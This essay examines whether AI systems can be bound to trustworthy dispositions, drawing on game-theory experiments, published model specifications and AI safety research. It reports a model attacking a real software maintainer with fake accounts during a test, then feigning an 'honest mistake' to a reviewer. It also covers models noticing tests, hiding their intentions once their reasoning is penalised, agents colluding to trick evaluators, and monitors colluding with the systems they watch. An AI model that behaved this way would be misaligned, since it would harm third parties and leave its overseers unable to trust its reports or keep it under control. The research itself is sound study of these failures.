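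However, calling a partner reliable can mean that their actions are predictable or that they will stay. Godwin's rescuer would always save the archbishop, so his wife can predict that he will leave her in the fire. If people wanted only to know what a partner would do, they would not object to him. The commitment theory implies that they also want the partner to stay.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

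A trust game would test these explanations better if it included strangers who could also use the money. Suppose the receiver holds 30 units and can either return 15 to the sender or give 15 to the strangers, which the experimenter would triple to 45. A loyal receiver would repay the sender, and a strictly impartial one would give the money to the strangers.

Participants would first say which choice they thought was right. They would then see how two receivers had behaved in many earlier rounds, one always repaying the sender and the other always giving to the strangers. Finally, they would choose between these receivers, knowing whether they themselves would be the sender or one of the strangers. The explanations predict different choices:

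| What people want in a partner | Choice as the sender | Choice as a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who won't abandon them | Loyal receiver | Impartial receiver |
| Someone who agrees with them | Whoever shares their view | Whoever shares their view |
| Someone predictable | No preference | No preference |
| Someone warm | Whoever seems warmer | Whoever seems warmer |

The most informative participants would be those whose views conflicted with their interests, such as a sender who thought the strangers should get the money. If these senders still chose the loyal receiver, it couldn't be because they agreed with the receiver. Running the game with pairs of friends as well as strangers would also show whether people who refuse to push the stranger are more loyal to their friends.

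A small change to the experiment would help answer Kahneman's question. Senders would choose between two receivers who had both repaid every time. One would say that debts must always be repaid, and the other that the money should go wherever it does the most good. If senders value a fixed rule only as evidence that the receiver will repay, a long enough record of repayment should make the second receiver as popular as the first. If senders still avoided the second receiver, they would want more from a partner than repayment, much as Ann might mind that Bob stayed with her on principle.

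## Whether training can give an AI system a binding disposition

An AI system that manages someone's money or negotiates for them creates the same difficulty as a human partner, because people have to rely on it before they know what it will do when the work gets hard. In Frank's theory, emotions make people reliable through their effect on behaviour. A system might therefore be as reliable as a loving spouse without feeling anything, as long as training shaped its behaviour in the same way. A binding emotion does four things for a partner:

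- It holds when the temptation is large.
- It lasts until the temptation comes.
- In the case of love and loyalty, it attaches to a particular person.
- The person who has it can't switch it off at will.

To replace such an emotion, an AI system would need a trained disposition (a stable behavioural tendency produced by training) that served the same function.

Most of these systems run on a language model, a program that learns from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. The text includes honest people and swindlers, and at this stage the model can imitate either. Developers then train it on examples of good answers and reward the responses they prefer, until it behaves fairly consistently. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes this as pushing models to act like a character with human-like characteristics. (Anthropic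 is the company that makes the Claude models.)

Training makes some responses more likely in situations like those the developer thought to include. A disposition can therefore be strong in familiar situations and weak elsewhere, and the developer may not know where it fails. Developers also reward models for finishing tasks, which can conflict with honesty or care for other people. For a language model, the nearest equivalent to the temptation of a salary or a rival suitor is probably an outcome that training rewarded.

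### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model cooperates only as a first reaction, working through the payoffs should make it cooperate less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that doesn't normally reason at length.

The experiment used a four-player public goods game. The experimenter doubles whatever the players contribute and divides it equally among them. A player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back, but if all four contribute 100, each gets back 200.

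GPT-4o contributed in 96 percent of trials when it answered directly, and in 33 percent when it first worked through 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also reduced cooperation, by 57.7 percent. But GPT-4o wrote the reasoning steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Some of the drop may come from instructions like that rather than from the reasoning itself.

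Li and Shirado compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers, running each game 100 times. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other must accept the division.

| Models (ordinary / reasoning) | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in public goods game | Share given away in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% | 50% / 42% |
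| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% | 47% / 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% | 49% / 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% | 41% / 32% |

The reasoning versions were less generous in every comparison, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek-V3 hardly ever cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without reasoning, while Claude nearly always cooperated even with it. So reasoning can undo a cooperative disposition, but it doesn't always. Only the Claude comparison used the same model with and without reasoning. The other three each compared two models that may also differ in other ways.

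Three other games tested whether models would give up some of their own payoff to punish unfair players, as an indignant person would. When the unfair player had wronged somebody else, GPT-4o punished in 98 percent of trials and o1 in 59 percent. The reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude punished more than the non-reasoning versions in some games and less in others.

Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o models earned an average of 3,932 points, and groups of four o1 models earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, much as a straightforward maximiser does among people who can't recognise one. GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, and o1 contributed more. In groups with two of each, the cooperation rate fell from 57.5 percent to below 50. The models couldn't leave a bad partner, so the experiment leaves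 out the mechanism that is supposed to make loyalty advantageous.

A second experiment gave models a way to enforce cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every copy chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one whose members couldn't. Each copy also got 20 tokens to keep or contribute. If all seven joined the same group, a contributor got back about 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

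Llama-3.3-70B, an ordinary model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about the same as the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier study. The reasoning model o1-mini averaged 5.4 and gave 5 or fewer in 69 percent of its choices, while the four ordinary models always gave more than 5.

Another reasoning model, o3-mini, contributed more at higher reasoning settings, which suggests that reasoning does not always make models selfish. It contributed 9.3 tokens at the low setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Its choices were less consistent at the high setting, where 30 percent were 5 tokens or fewer, but that percentage comes from a single run.

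The models' explanations also make it harder to tell calculating partners from cooperative ones. One of o1-mini's explanations was that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". But Llama, which contributed everything, also gave explanations that included its own payoff and the possibility that others would reward it. If that explanation is accurate, Llama resembles the patient Ann in the repeated game, who cooperates because it benefits her.

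None of these models had anything at stake, and their training data presumably included writing about such games. A reasoning model that defects may be giving the textbook answer to what looks like an economics problem, as Frank suspected the Yale students were doing. Behaviour also depended heavily on the set-up. DeepSeek-V3 contributed in only 23 percent of Li and Shirado's one-shot games, but gave an average of 14.3 tokens out of 20 in the repeated game with rewards and punishments. All the models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models would play.

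### What Mythos 5 answered and what it did

A better test of a disposition is a long task in which breaking the rules would help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, came across such a case by accident in July 2026, when it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. After permitted methods failed, the model attacked a real software project on the internet, whose maintainer was not involved in the test, and used fake accounts to press for approval of malicious code.

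XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when a human reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake" and appeared to correct them while trying to add the malicious code again. Rosenstock and O'Connor's models of guilt include players who do the same, apologising and then defecting as before.

The attack failed, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that it caused no real-world harm. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and it was running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. These conditions made the attack possible, but they don't explain why the model attempted it.

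*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. During long tasks, a model works partly from a written summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue the task and, separately, asked it whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

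After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that attacking would be harmful and outside the rules, but it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Here the system's avowed disposition (what it states about how one ought to act) differs from its operative one (what governs its actions). The explicit prohibition worked in 22 of 25 samples, whereas evidence that a real person would suffer had no measurable effect. A partner wants the reverse from guilt. Ann's guilt is useful to Bob because it is a response to hurting him, and it works even in situations that no rule covers.

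Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered that attacking would harm real people. Only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 didn't. The result depends somewhat on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models, including Mythos 5.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5's training in good behaviour carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't have enough information about its training to check. Their explanation is plausible because a developer can easily train a model on millions of short questions. Similarly, if Bob asks Ann over dinner whether she would ever betray him, she may answer honestly without knowing what she will do when she is desperate.

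The model's written reasoning suggests how its good judgement failed to stop it. Mythos 5 often concluded, for bad reasons, that the maintainer was a simulated character. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. Mythos 5 also reached this conclusion more often as the task went on, although the evidence for it hadn't improved. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive was finishing the task.

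Reed and DeScioli's account of emotion raised the possibility that guilt shrinks as the gain from cheating grows. Here, the belief that would have made an attack wrong seems to have weakened when it stood in the way of one. Some attacks involved no such excuse, because the models often didn't consider harm at all. They reasoned explicitly about harm in 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model.

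### Good behaviour that may not last

The same researchers tested eight models on 100 other simulated security challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and the main reason it gave when it did not.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or against the rules |
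| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or against the rules |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or against the rules |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect record, but they don't deserve the same trust. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult, so it might attack if that changed. Ann built up a similar record while cooperation happened to suit her.

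Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did far better than Mythos 5. They were also much more likely to reason that they might be in a test, which Mythos 5 did in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether these models have better dispositions or are better at noticing tests. People in Engeler and Raihani's experiments behaved better when they knew someone was watching, and the experimenters could measure the difference by hiding the observer. Testers can't easily measure this difference in a model that suspects an observer whether or not there is one.

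By contrast, the rate of attempts rose across OpenAI's models, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it might be more careful if it believed the victims were real. Suspicion can therefore distort the rates in either direction, because a model may behave better than usual if it suspects a test of its character and worse if it merely thinks nothing is real.

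Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day as AISI. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. It called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). It also suggests that better training may have helped the newer models, as XenoSpectrum notes in comparing the two analyses. Unlike AISI, Anthropic knows how it trained those models, but it also has an interest in that explanation being true.

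Such failures may be rare. After four earlier incidents in security tests, Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases as severe. But a low average rate only moderately reassures someone looking for a partner, who also needs to know how the system behaves on the few occasions when breaking the rules would help most.

### Attachment to one person

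Love binds a husband to his wife in particular, and not to her twin. But a developer usually offers the same model to everyone, so any disposition it gained in training is the same for every user. Mostly text ties an assistant to one user, Ann, such as instructions to act for her and stored notes about her. Another copy with Bob's notes would be just as committed to Bob, and could be negotiating against Ann.

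This is closer to a lawyer's loyalty than a friend's. A good lawyer fights hard for a client without loving them, and would have fought as hard for the other side if that side had hired them first. That's enough for many purposes, and it may be better than love, because the client can dismiss the lawyer without hurting anyone. But it doesn't solve the banker's paradox. If Ann falls ill and can no longer pay for her assistant, she may lose it just when she needs it most, however loyally it has behaved.

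The experiments on cooperation can't show whether models form anything like a personal tie. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the players new identifiers in every round, so no model could favour a partner that had treated it well.

### Emotion-like states inside a model

A model might have an internal state that functions like guilt or love. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each is a vector, a pattern in the numbers that the model computes as it processes text. The vector for an emotion becomes active when the text depicts a character showing that emotion. When a user wrote that everything was terrible, the "loving" vector became active before Claude began its sympathetic reply and stayed active during it.

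Anthropic reports that the vectors for positive emotions correlated with the model's preferences. To test whether they also affected those preferences, the researchers altered the vectors directly, a technique called steering, and found that the preferences changed. Such an effect is part of what Frank's theory requires, because guilt binds Ann by making her prefer honesty to an extra 2.

The theory also requires the state to last and to withstand temptation. A "loving" pattern that appears during one reply to a sad person looks more like sympathy than attachment, and would presumably appear for the next sad person too. Researchers could test the comparison with guilt more directly by having a model play Ann's part in the prisoner's dilemma and raising the payoff for cheating from 6 to 12 and then to 50. If a guilt vector weakened as the payoff rose, it would fail when Bob most needed it.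 If the model cooperated just as often after the researchers suppressed the vector, something else was producing the cooperation.

Behaviour that looks emotional is poor evidence of a binding disposition. Anthropic describes an autonomous AI agent that submitted code to a software library and, when the maintainer rejected it, published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. A person who did that would probably be furious. The agent may only have been persisting with its task. If so, it would have stopped as soon as another approach looked more promising, whereas a furious person might have kept going out of spite.

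Steering experiments don't show whether a model feels anything. Stanford's Luo Lab considers it debatable whether a model's computations can even teach us about those in biological brains. The commitment theory doesn't depend on whether the model feels anything, since an unfelt state that reliably kept a system honest would protect Bob as well as a felt one. He might still care about the difference for its own sake.

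### Who can switch it off

Steering also exposes a weakness in any binding that works this way. If researchers can change a model's preferences by turning up an emotion vector, someone with the same access can turn it down. A developer can also retrain the model, and a new instruction can redirect it without retraining. Human feelings aren't completely fixed either, and Frank thought people could cultivate honesty or let it decay. But such changes take years and are hard to make on purpose, and nobody can change Ann's feelings overnight without her noticing.

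Suppose Ann reorganises her business around an AI assistant, and there is a 40 percent chance that the developer will change it in a way that makes her investment worthless, perhaps by having it favour suppliers who pay. If the stakes are the same as when Bob had a 40 percent chance of leaving for a better option, she gains nothing on average. The assistant itself may be incorruptible, but the developer can still be tempted to change it, which is an ordinary commitment problem.

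A disposition that nobody could change would solve this problem, but it would create a worse one, because training can also produce harmful dispositions. Training made Mythos 5 ready to attack strangers, and everyone is better off if Anthropic can train that readiness away. Binding emotions go wrong in people too, as they did in the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys. An AI system that had a mistaken disposition and could resist correction would be less like a faithful spouse than like the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which nobody could switch off.

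Ann needs something more limited. The assistant shouldn't be able to argue itself out of its disposition halfway through a task, as Mythos 5 seems to have done, and the developer shouldn't be able to change that disposition secretly or without notice. Training might eventually provide the first protection, but it can't provide the second, because the developer controls the training. For the second, Ann would have to rely on something that binds the developer, such as a public statement that outsiders can check.

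## Whether publishing and inspecting an AI system's dispositions can replace visible emotion

A blush is only indirect evidence of what a person will do. With software, people may be able to read the disposition itself. Suppose Ann and Bob each write a program to play the prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. Ann's program cooperates if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise defects.

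If Bob submits a copy of Ann's program, both programs cooperate and he gets 4. If he submits anything else, hers defects and he gets at most 2. Ann faces the same choice, so neither gains by switching programs. Cooperation is therefore stable in a single round, even though both players care only about their own payoffs.

Moshe Tennenholtz called this kind of outcome a program equilibrium in 2004. Ann's promise gave Bob no information because she could still defect afterwards, but her program will play the game for her, so he can learn what it will do by reading it. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, credit Howard and McAfee with describing the same program earlier. They add that in the 1980s Binmore, who later doubted that faces reveal dispositions, considered machines that exchange their code and still thought it irrational for them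 to cooperate.

### Cooperation by proof

Programs that cooperate only when their code matches can fail to cooperate because of trivial differences. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if Bob copies Ann's program but changes a comment, which has no effect on what the program does, the two programs will defect against each other.

Barasz and colleagues replaced the matching test with a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will cooperate, and it defects otherwise. As long as its methods never prove anything false, no program can exploit it.

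Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each first needs a proof that the other will cooperate. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The logician Martin Löb showed that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Both FairBots therefore find a proof of P and cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages.

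FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, which earns it 4 when it could have earned 6 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself but exploits unconditional cooperators. The philosopher Peter Danielson had reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Morality* (1992). He turned Gauthier's constrained maximisers into computer programs that could inspect one another, and argued that a rational player would cooperate only with those whose cooperation depended on its own. So making dispositions readable doesn't necessarily favour unconditional attachment. If everyone can see that a partner will stay whatever happens, they have less reason to treat that partner well.

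Real programs can't search for proofs forever. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study programs that search only for proofs up to a maximum length. One such program, DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate. It cooperates with itself if the limit is long enough. Another, CupodBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect.

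When DupocBot meets CupodBot, neither finds a proof, so each falls back on its default. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, which with Ann and Bob's payoffs gives DupocBot 6 and CupodBot 0. Two CupodBots defect against each other, because Löb's reasoning leads them to a proof of defection. At least among these programs, requiring evidence before trusting is much safer than trusting until there is evidence of betrayal.

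### Language models as readers

Proofs about arbitrary programs are rarely practical. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's code. The top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

Language models are better at predicting a program's behavior from its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model was right 88 percent of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84 percent with every name in the code scrambled.

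If a reader that was 88 percent accurate made mistakes equally often in both directions, it would trust cooperative programs about seven times as often as uncooperative ones. The students who tried to predict each other's choices after talking for half an hour had a ratio of about 1.5. With a ratio of seven, once constrained maximisers made up about a sixth of the population, they would do better than straightforward maximisers. But nobody had written these programs to fool a reader.

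In a further experiment, a model wrote a new program for each of ten rounds after seeing its opponent's previous one. Only copies told to deceive when it would help regularly wrote code meant to mislead, and they didn't do much better than their opponents. But when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated evolution in the prisoner's dilemma, a population of deceivers and a population of cooperators were each stable, so mimics can survive even when everyone can read the code.

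In Glass, players published their strategies in plain English instead of code. One player read the other's strategy and either split a sum equally or took it all. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what the strategy implied. Of nine strategies, the most successful was to share with exactly those who would share in return. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. Because a model interpreted the strategies, they didn't have to match word for word, but the model could misread them. Glass calculates that a player loses about five times as much from being wrongly refused a share as from wrongly sharing with someone else.

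### Why real systems are harder to read

In Glass's game, the published strategy determines what the player does. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can tell whether a model is honest just by looking at them.

Checking whether two models are identical is easier but not very useful. According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), exact copies would need the same base model, weight rounding, surrounding software and instructions. Ann's assistant and Bob's assistant would fail each other's test because each has notes about its own user.

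Partial information may be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues gave programs an imperfect signal of which program they were facing, and measured transparency as the share of uncertainty that the signal removed. When programs required 80 percent confidence before cooperating, every stable outcome at 47 percent transparency was mutual defection. At 48 percent, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed complete transparency to cooperate. These figures come from eight simple programs, which Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge differ greatly from neural networks.

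They also regard this cooperation as a danger. If Bob uses one AI system to monitor another, he needs the monitor to report any misconduct. But if the two systems can read each other well enough to trust each other, they may agree to keep quiet about it, so transparency between them could make them unreliable to him.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

Since people can't read a disposition from a model's weights, developers publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI reorganised its description, the Model Spec, in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec now has five basic values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

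Some parts of the Spec are firmer than others. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that "root-level" instructions can come only from the Spec itself. Users can explicitly override user-level principles, and guidelines are weaker still, because a model can infer from context that they don't apply.

Under one root-level rule, OpenAI's models should treat the side effects of their actions as real, even if the task looks like a test, unless they have explicit instructions otherwise. This rule addresses Mythos 5's frequent excuse that its target was simulated.

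Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026. According to Fortune (2026), Claude uses the constitution's principles to criticise and revise its own answers during training. The constitution includes a few "hard constraints", such as never giving meaningful help with a bioweapons attack. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) mentions another, against acting to "kill or disempower" humanity. Most of the rest is broad principles. Anthropic grants that fixed rules make behaviour more predictable and easier to test, but worries that models will apply them badly in situations nobody anticipated.

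| | Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed conduct | Red lines and other root-level rules | Hard constraints |
| Room for judgment | Applying the five values, interpreting what people want, and most defaults | Most other conduct, guided by broad principles |
| Who can adjust behaviour in use | Developers of applications, then users, within OpenAI's limits | Businesses that deploy Claude, then users, within Anthropic's limits |
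| Who can rewrite the document | OpenAI | Anthropic |

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Character is closer to what people want from a friend, but rules make clearer commitments. If a model helps with a bioweapon, it has plainly broken a rule, but people could argue indefinitely about whether it acted with care. ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* expresses doubt that the constitution makes Claude's answers even predictable.

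The hard constraints also resemble the unopened envelope. Anthropic asks Claude to keep to them even when it meets a seemingly compelling argument for an exception, including one of its own. A model that did this couldn't talk itself out of its disposition halfway through a task. But the constraints cover only a few extreme cases. Whether Claude would put Ann's interests above those of a supplier who pays Anthropic depends mostly on the broad principles.

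Both companies can also change their documents. Storyboard18 reports that Anthropic calls its constitution a "living document". In October, OpenAI moved its principle about controlling and communicating side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can now override it. Mowshowitz regretted the change, though it may have made little practical difference. He could at least see it, because OpenAI had published both versions.

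But a company can retrain a model without changing the document, and the model may never have matched it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The constitution had been public for six months when Mythos 5 attacked the software project. To rely on either document, Ann needs separate evidence of how the model behaves.

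### Testing under temptation

The simplest way to get such evidence is to tempt a model repeatedly. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted without being bound by its announcement.

Claude Opus 4.6 followed through on all 1,000 of its announcements in one game but broke 62 percent in another. GPT-5.2 broke 15 percent in the first game and 97 percent in a game about sharing a restaurant bill. So observers could not have predicted much about either model's behavior in one game from its record in another.

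A model can break its announcement in a way that helps the other players. In the restaurant game, players split the bill, so each is tempted to order an expensive meal. Llama-4-Maverick usually announced that it would order the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, which left the group better off. A selfish model can also be honest. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Grok cooperated only 16 percent of the time but rarely deceived anyone, while Qwen broke 13 percent of its 143 explicit promises.

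Even a large number of tests provides limited assurance. If a model passes all of 300 independent tests, a tester can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than 1 percent of the time in similar situations. It could still fail several times in 1,000 such situations at work. The tests also don't establish what it would do if the temptation were stronger.

A model may also have a good record only because it recognised the tests, as may be true of the newer Claude models. A model that reliably followed OpenAI's rule about side effects would behave the same way whether or not it suspected a test, but testers can't use tests it recognises to confirm that it follows the rule.

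### Reasoning as visible looking

If an AI system writes out its reasoning, Bob may be able to see whether it looked in the envelope and read its calculation. In the conditions where Shi and colleagues saw the most broken announcements, more than 90 percent of the breaks were in the model's private plan, so someone who had read the plan could have predicted them. One exception was GPT-5.2, which had planned less than 5 percent of its broken announcements in a game where one player has to make a sacrifice or everyone loses.

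Shi and colleagues warn that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces a model's behaviour. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answers to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25 percent of the time.

Punishing a model for visible calculation can teach it to calculate in secret. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI researchers studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to. When they trained it with a penalty for such thoughts, it learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. Developers who want a model's reasoning to be informative therefore have to avoid penalising what it contains.

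Someone inspecting a model's reasoning also has to know what to look for, since cooperative models sometimes mention their own payoffs and the reasoning of harmful ones may not mention harm. Reasoning that works out what the model could gain by breaking a rule but omits the harm to others would be more worrying than a mention of payoffs alone.

### Probes and audits

A probe is a simple program that learns to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity, such as the pattern that accompanies a lie. It is the closest equivalent to a blush, because the model doesn't choose to display the pattern. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), from the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, describes a probe that caught 95 to 99 percent of a model's deceptive answers when set to flag only 1 percent of ordinary chat answers.

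Bob could tolerate that false-alarm rate in a single round of the envelope game. But if an honest assistant writes 50 messages during a task, and false alarms occur independently, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent. So when an alarm occurs, Bob would do better to look more closely than to leave.

A probe for lying would also miss some betrayals. If Mythos 5 had really persuaded itself that its victim was simulated, it might have shown no sign of deceit, just as a fickle suitor shows none while he is in love. And if developers train a model until the probe no longer detects lying, they may only teach it to avoid detection, in a faster version of the arms race between deceivers and sceptics.

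Bob needs access to the model's weights to run the probe himself. Usually only the developer has that access, so Bob has to trust the developer's report or find an auditor who can check it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic gave a model a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model failed. So an audit may be unreliable if the developer decides how much the auditor can see. The findings may also stop being true when the developer next updates the model.

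Investigators can still discover things nobody thought to test for. Duclaux and colleagues mention reports by OpenAI and the independent evaluator METR on AI agents that worked together to trick an evaluator. The agents behaved like loyal partners, but to each other, and some ended their own runs to get information for the others.

### Penalties for the developer

A contract or a law can bind the developer without anyone inspecting the model's dispositions. Suppose a developer could make $10 million by secretly having Ann's assistant favour suppliers who pay, with a one-in-five chance of being caught. The penalty would have to be more than $50 million to deter the developer.

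Existing penalties can be much smaller. A California law signed in 2025 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The law makes a published intention more like a commitment, but it covers only catastrophic risks, so it wouldn't protect Ann from biased advice about suppliers.

The developer might lose far more than $50 million if its customers left. But that depends on customers finding out that it broke its word and having somewhere else to go, and Ann may find it hard to switch because she has already reorganised her business around this assistant. A developer that keeps its word only to avoid these losses is a calculating helper. Ann can still rely on it while the expected penalty is larger than the gain from breaking its word, and she may find it easier to estimate those amounts than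 to judge a person's sincerity.

It also matters who can impose the penalty. Ann can ask for one in her contract, but the maintainer whose project Mythos 5 attacked had no contract with anyone involved. Strangers like him depend on the law to make developers pay for the harm their systems do. If developers have to pay, they have a reason to build assistants that refuse to help Ann when doing so would hurt someone else. She may sometimes resent these refusals.

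Liability can also make an assistant less helpful without protecting anyone. If Ann is seriously ill and asks about a risky treatment, a bad outcome and a lawsuit are both more likely than if she were healthy. A developer worried about being sued may train the assistant to tell her only to see a doctor, even if she has seen several and needs help understanding what they told her. This is another version of the banker's paradox, in which the developer is avoiding legal costs rather than the sacrifices a friend would have to make.

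Claude's constitution gives Anthropic's interests general precedence over those of users, according to an article by the legal scholar Yuval Shany quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. Shany credits the company with openness about considerations that might be uncomfortable to discuss. If his reading of the constitution is right, Ann could verify that Claude followed it and still have reason to worry that Claude would put Anthropic's interests before hers.

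## How people respond to AI partners and advisers

Most people judge an AI system by what it recommends, how it treats them and how it comes across, much as they judge one another. Few will ever run a probe on one or compare its behaviour with its developer's constitution. If they carry over the habits that the commitment theory describes, they are likely to be wary of a machine that seems to calculate consequences and to trust it more if it seems to care about them.

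### Moral advice from a machine

*People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 people in the UK. In the first, 1,008 people read dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill the people hiding with it. An adviser either recommended killing one person for the greater good or rejected it because killing is wrong. Some participants read that the adviser was a human expert, and others that it was an AI system. The second study, with 1,030 people, added choices between helping strangers and helping someone closer, such as whether an engineer should spend a week building houses for charity or keeping her housebound mother company.

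In both studies, participants trusted the AI adviser less than the human one, were less willing to rely on it in future, and blamed people more for following its advice. In the second study, trust was roughly 0.29 standard deviations higher for human advisers than for AI advisers, and roughly 0.42 standard deviations higher for advisers that rejected the consequentialist option. Participants still tended to rate their trust in the AI above the midpoint of the scale.

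Much of the distrust of advisers who gave consequentialist advice came from participants disagreeing with the advice. When Myers and Everett controlled for participants' own views, advisers who put strangers before family lost no trust, while those who recommended killing someone still lost a little. In the second study, human advisers lost more trust than AI advisers for recommending killing, but there was no such difference in the first study.

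People may forgive an AI adviser more readily than a human for consequentialist reasoning because they expect it from a machine. Participants were more surprised when an AI adviser rejected the consequentialist option than when a human did. In the last study, 377 people compared four unlabelled advisers on whether a man should kill one colleague to stop a bomb from killing the others. One adviser always recommended killing, one never did, one did only when it would save 1,000 people instead of five, and one did only when the person who had to kill was a woman. When asked which was most likely to be an AI, 48.5 percent of participants chose the one that always recommended killing, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

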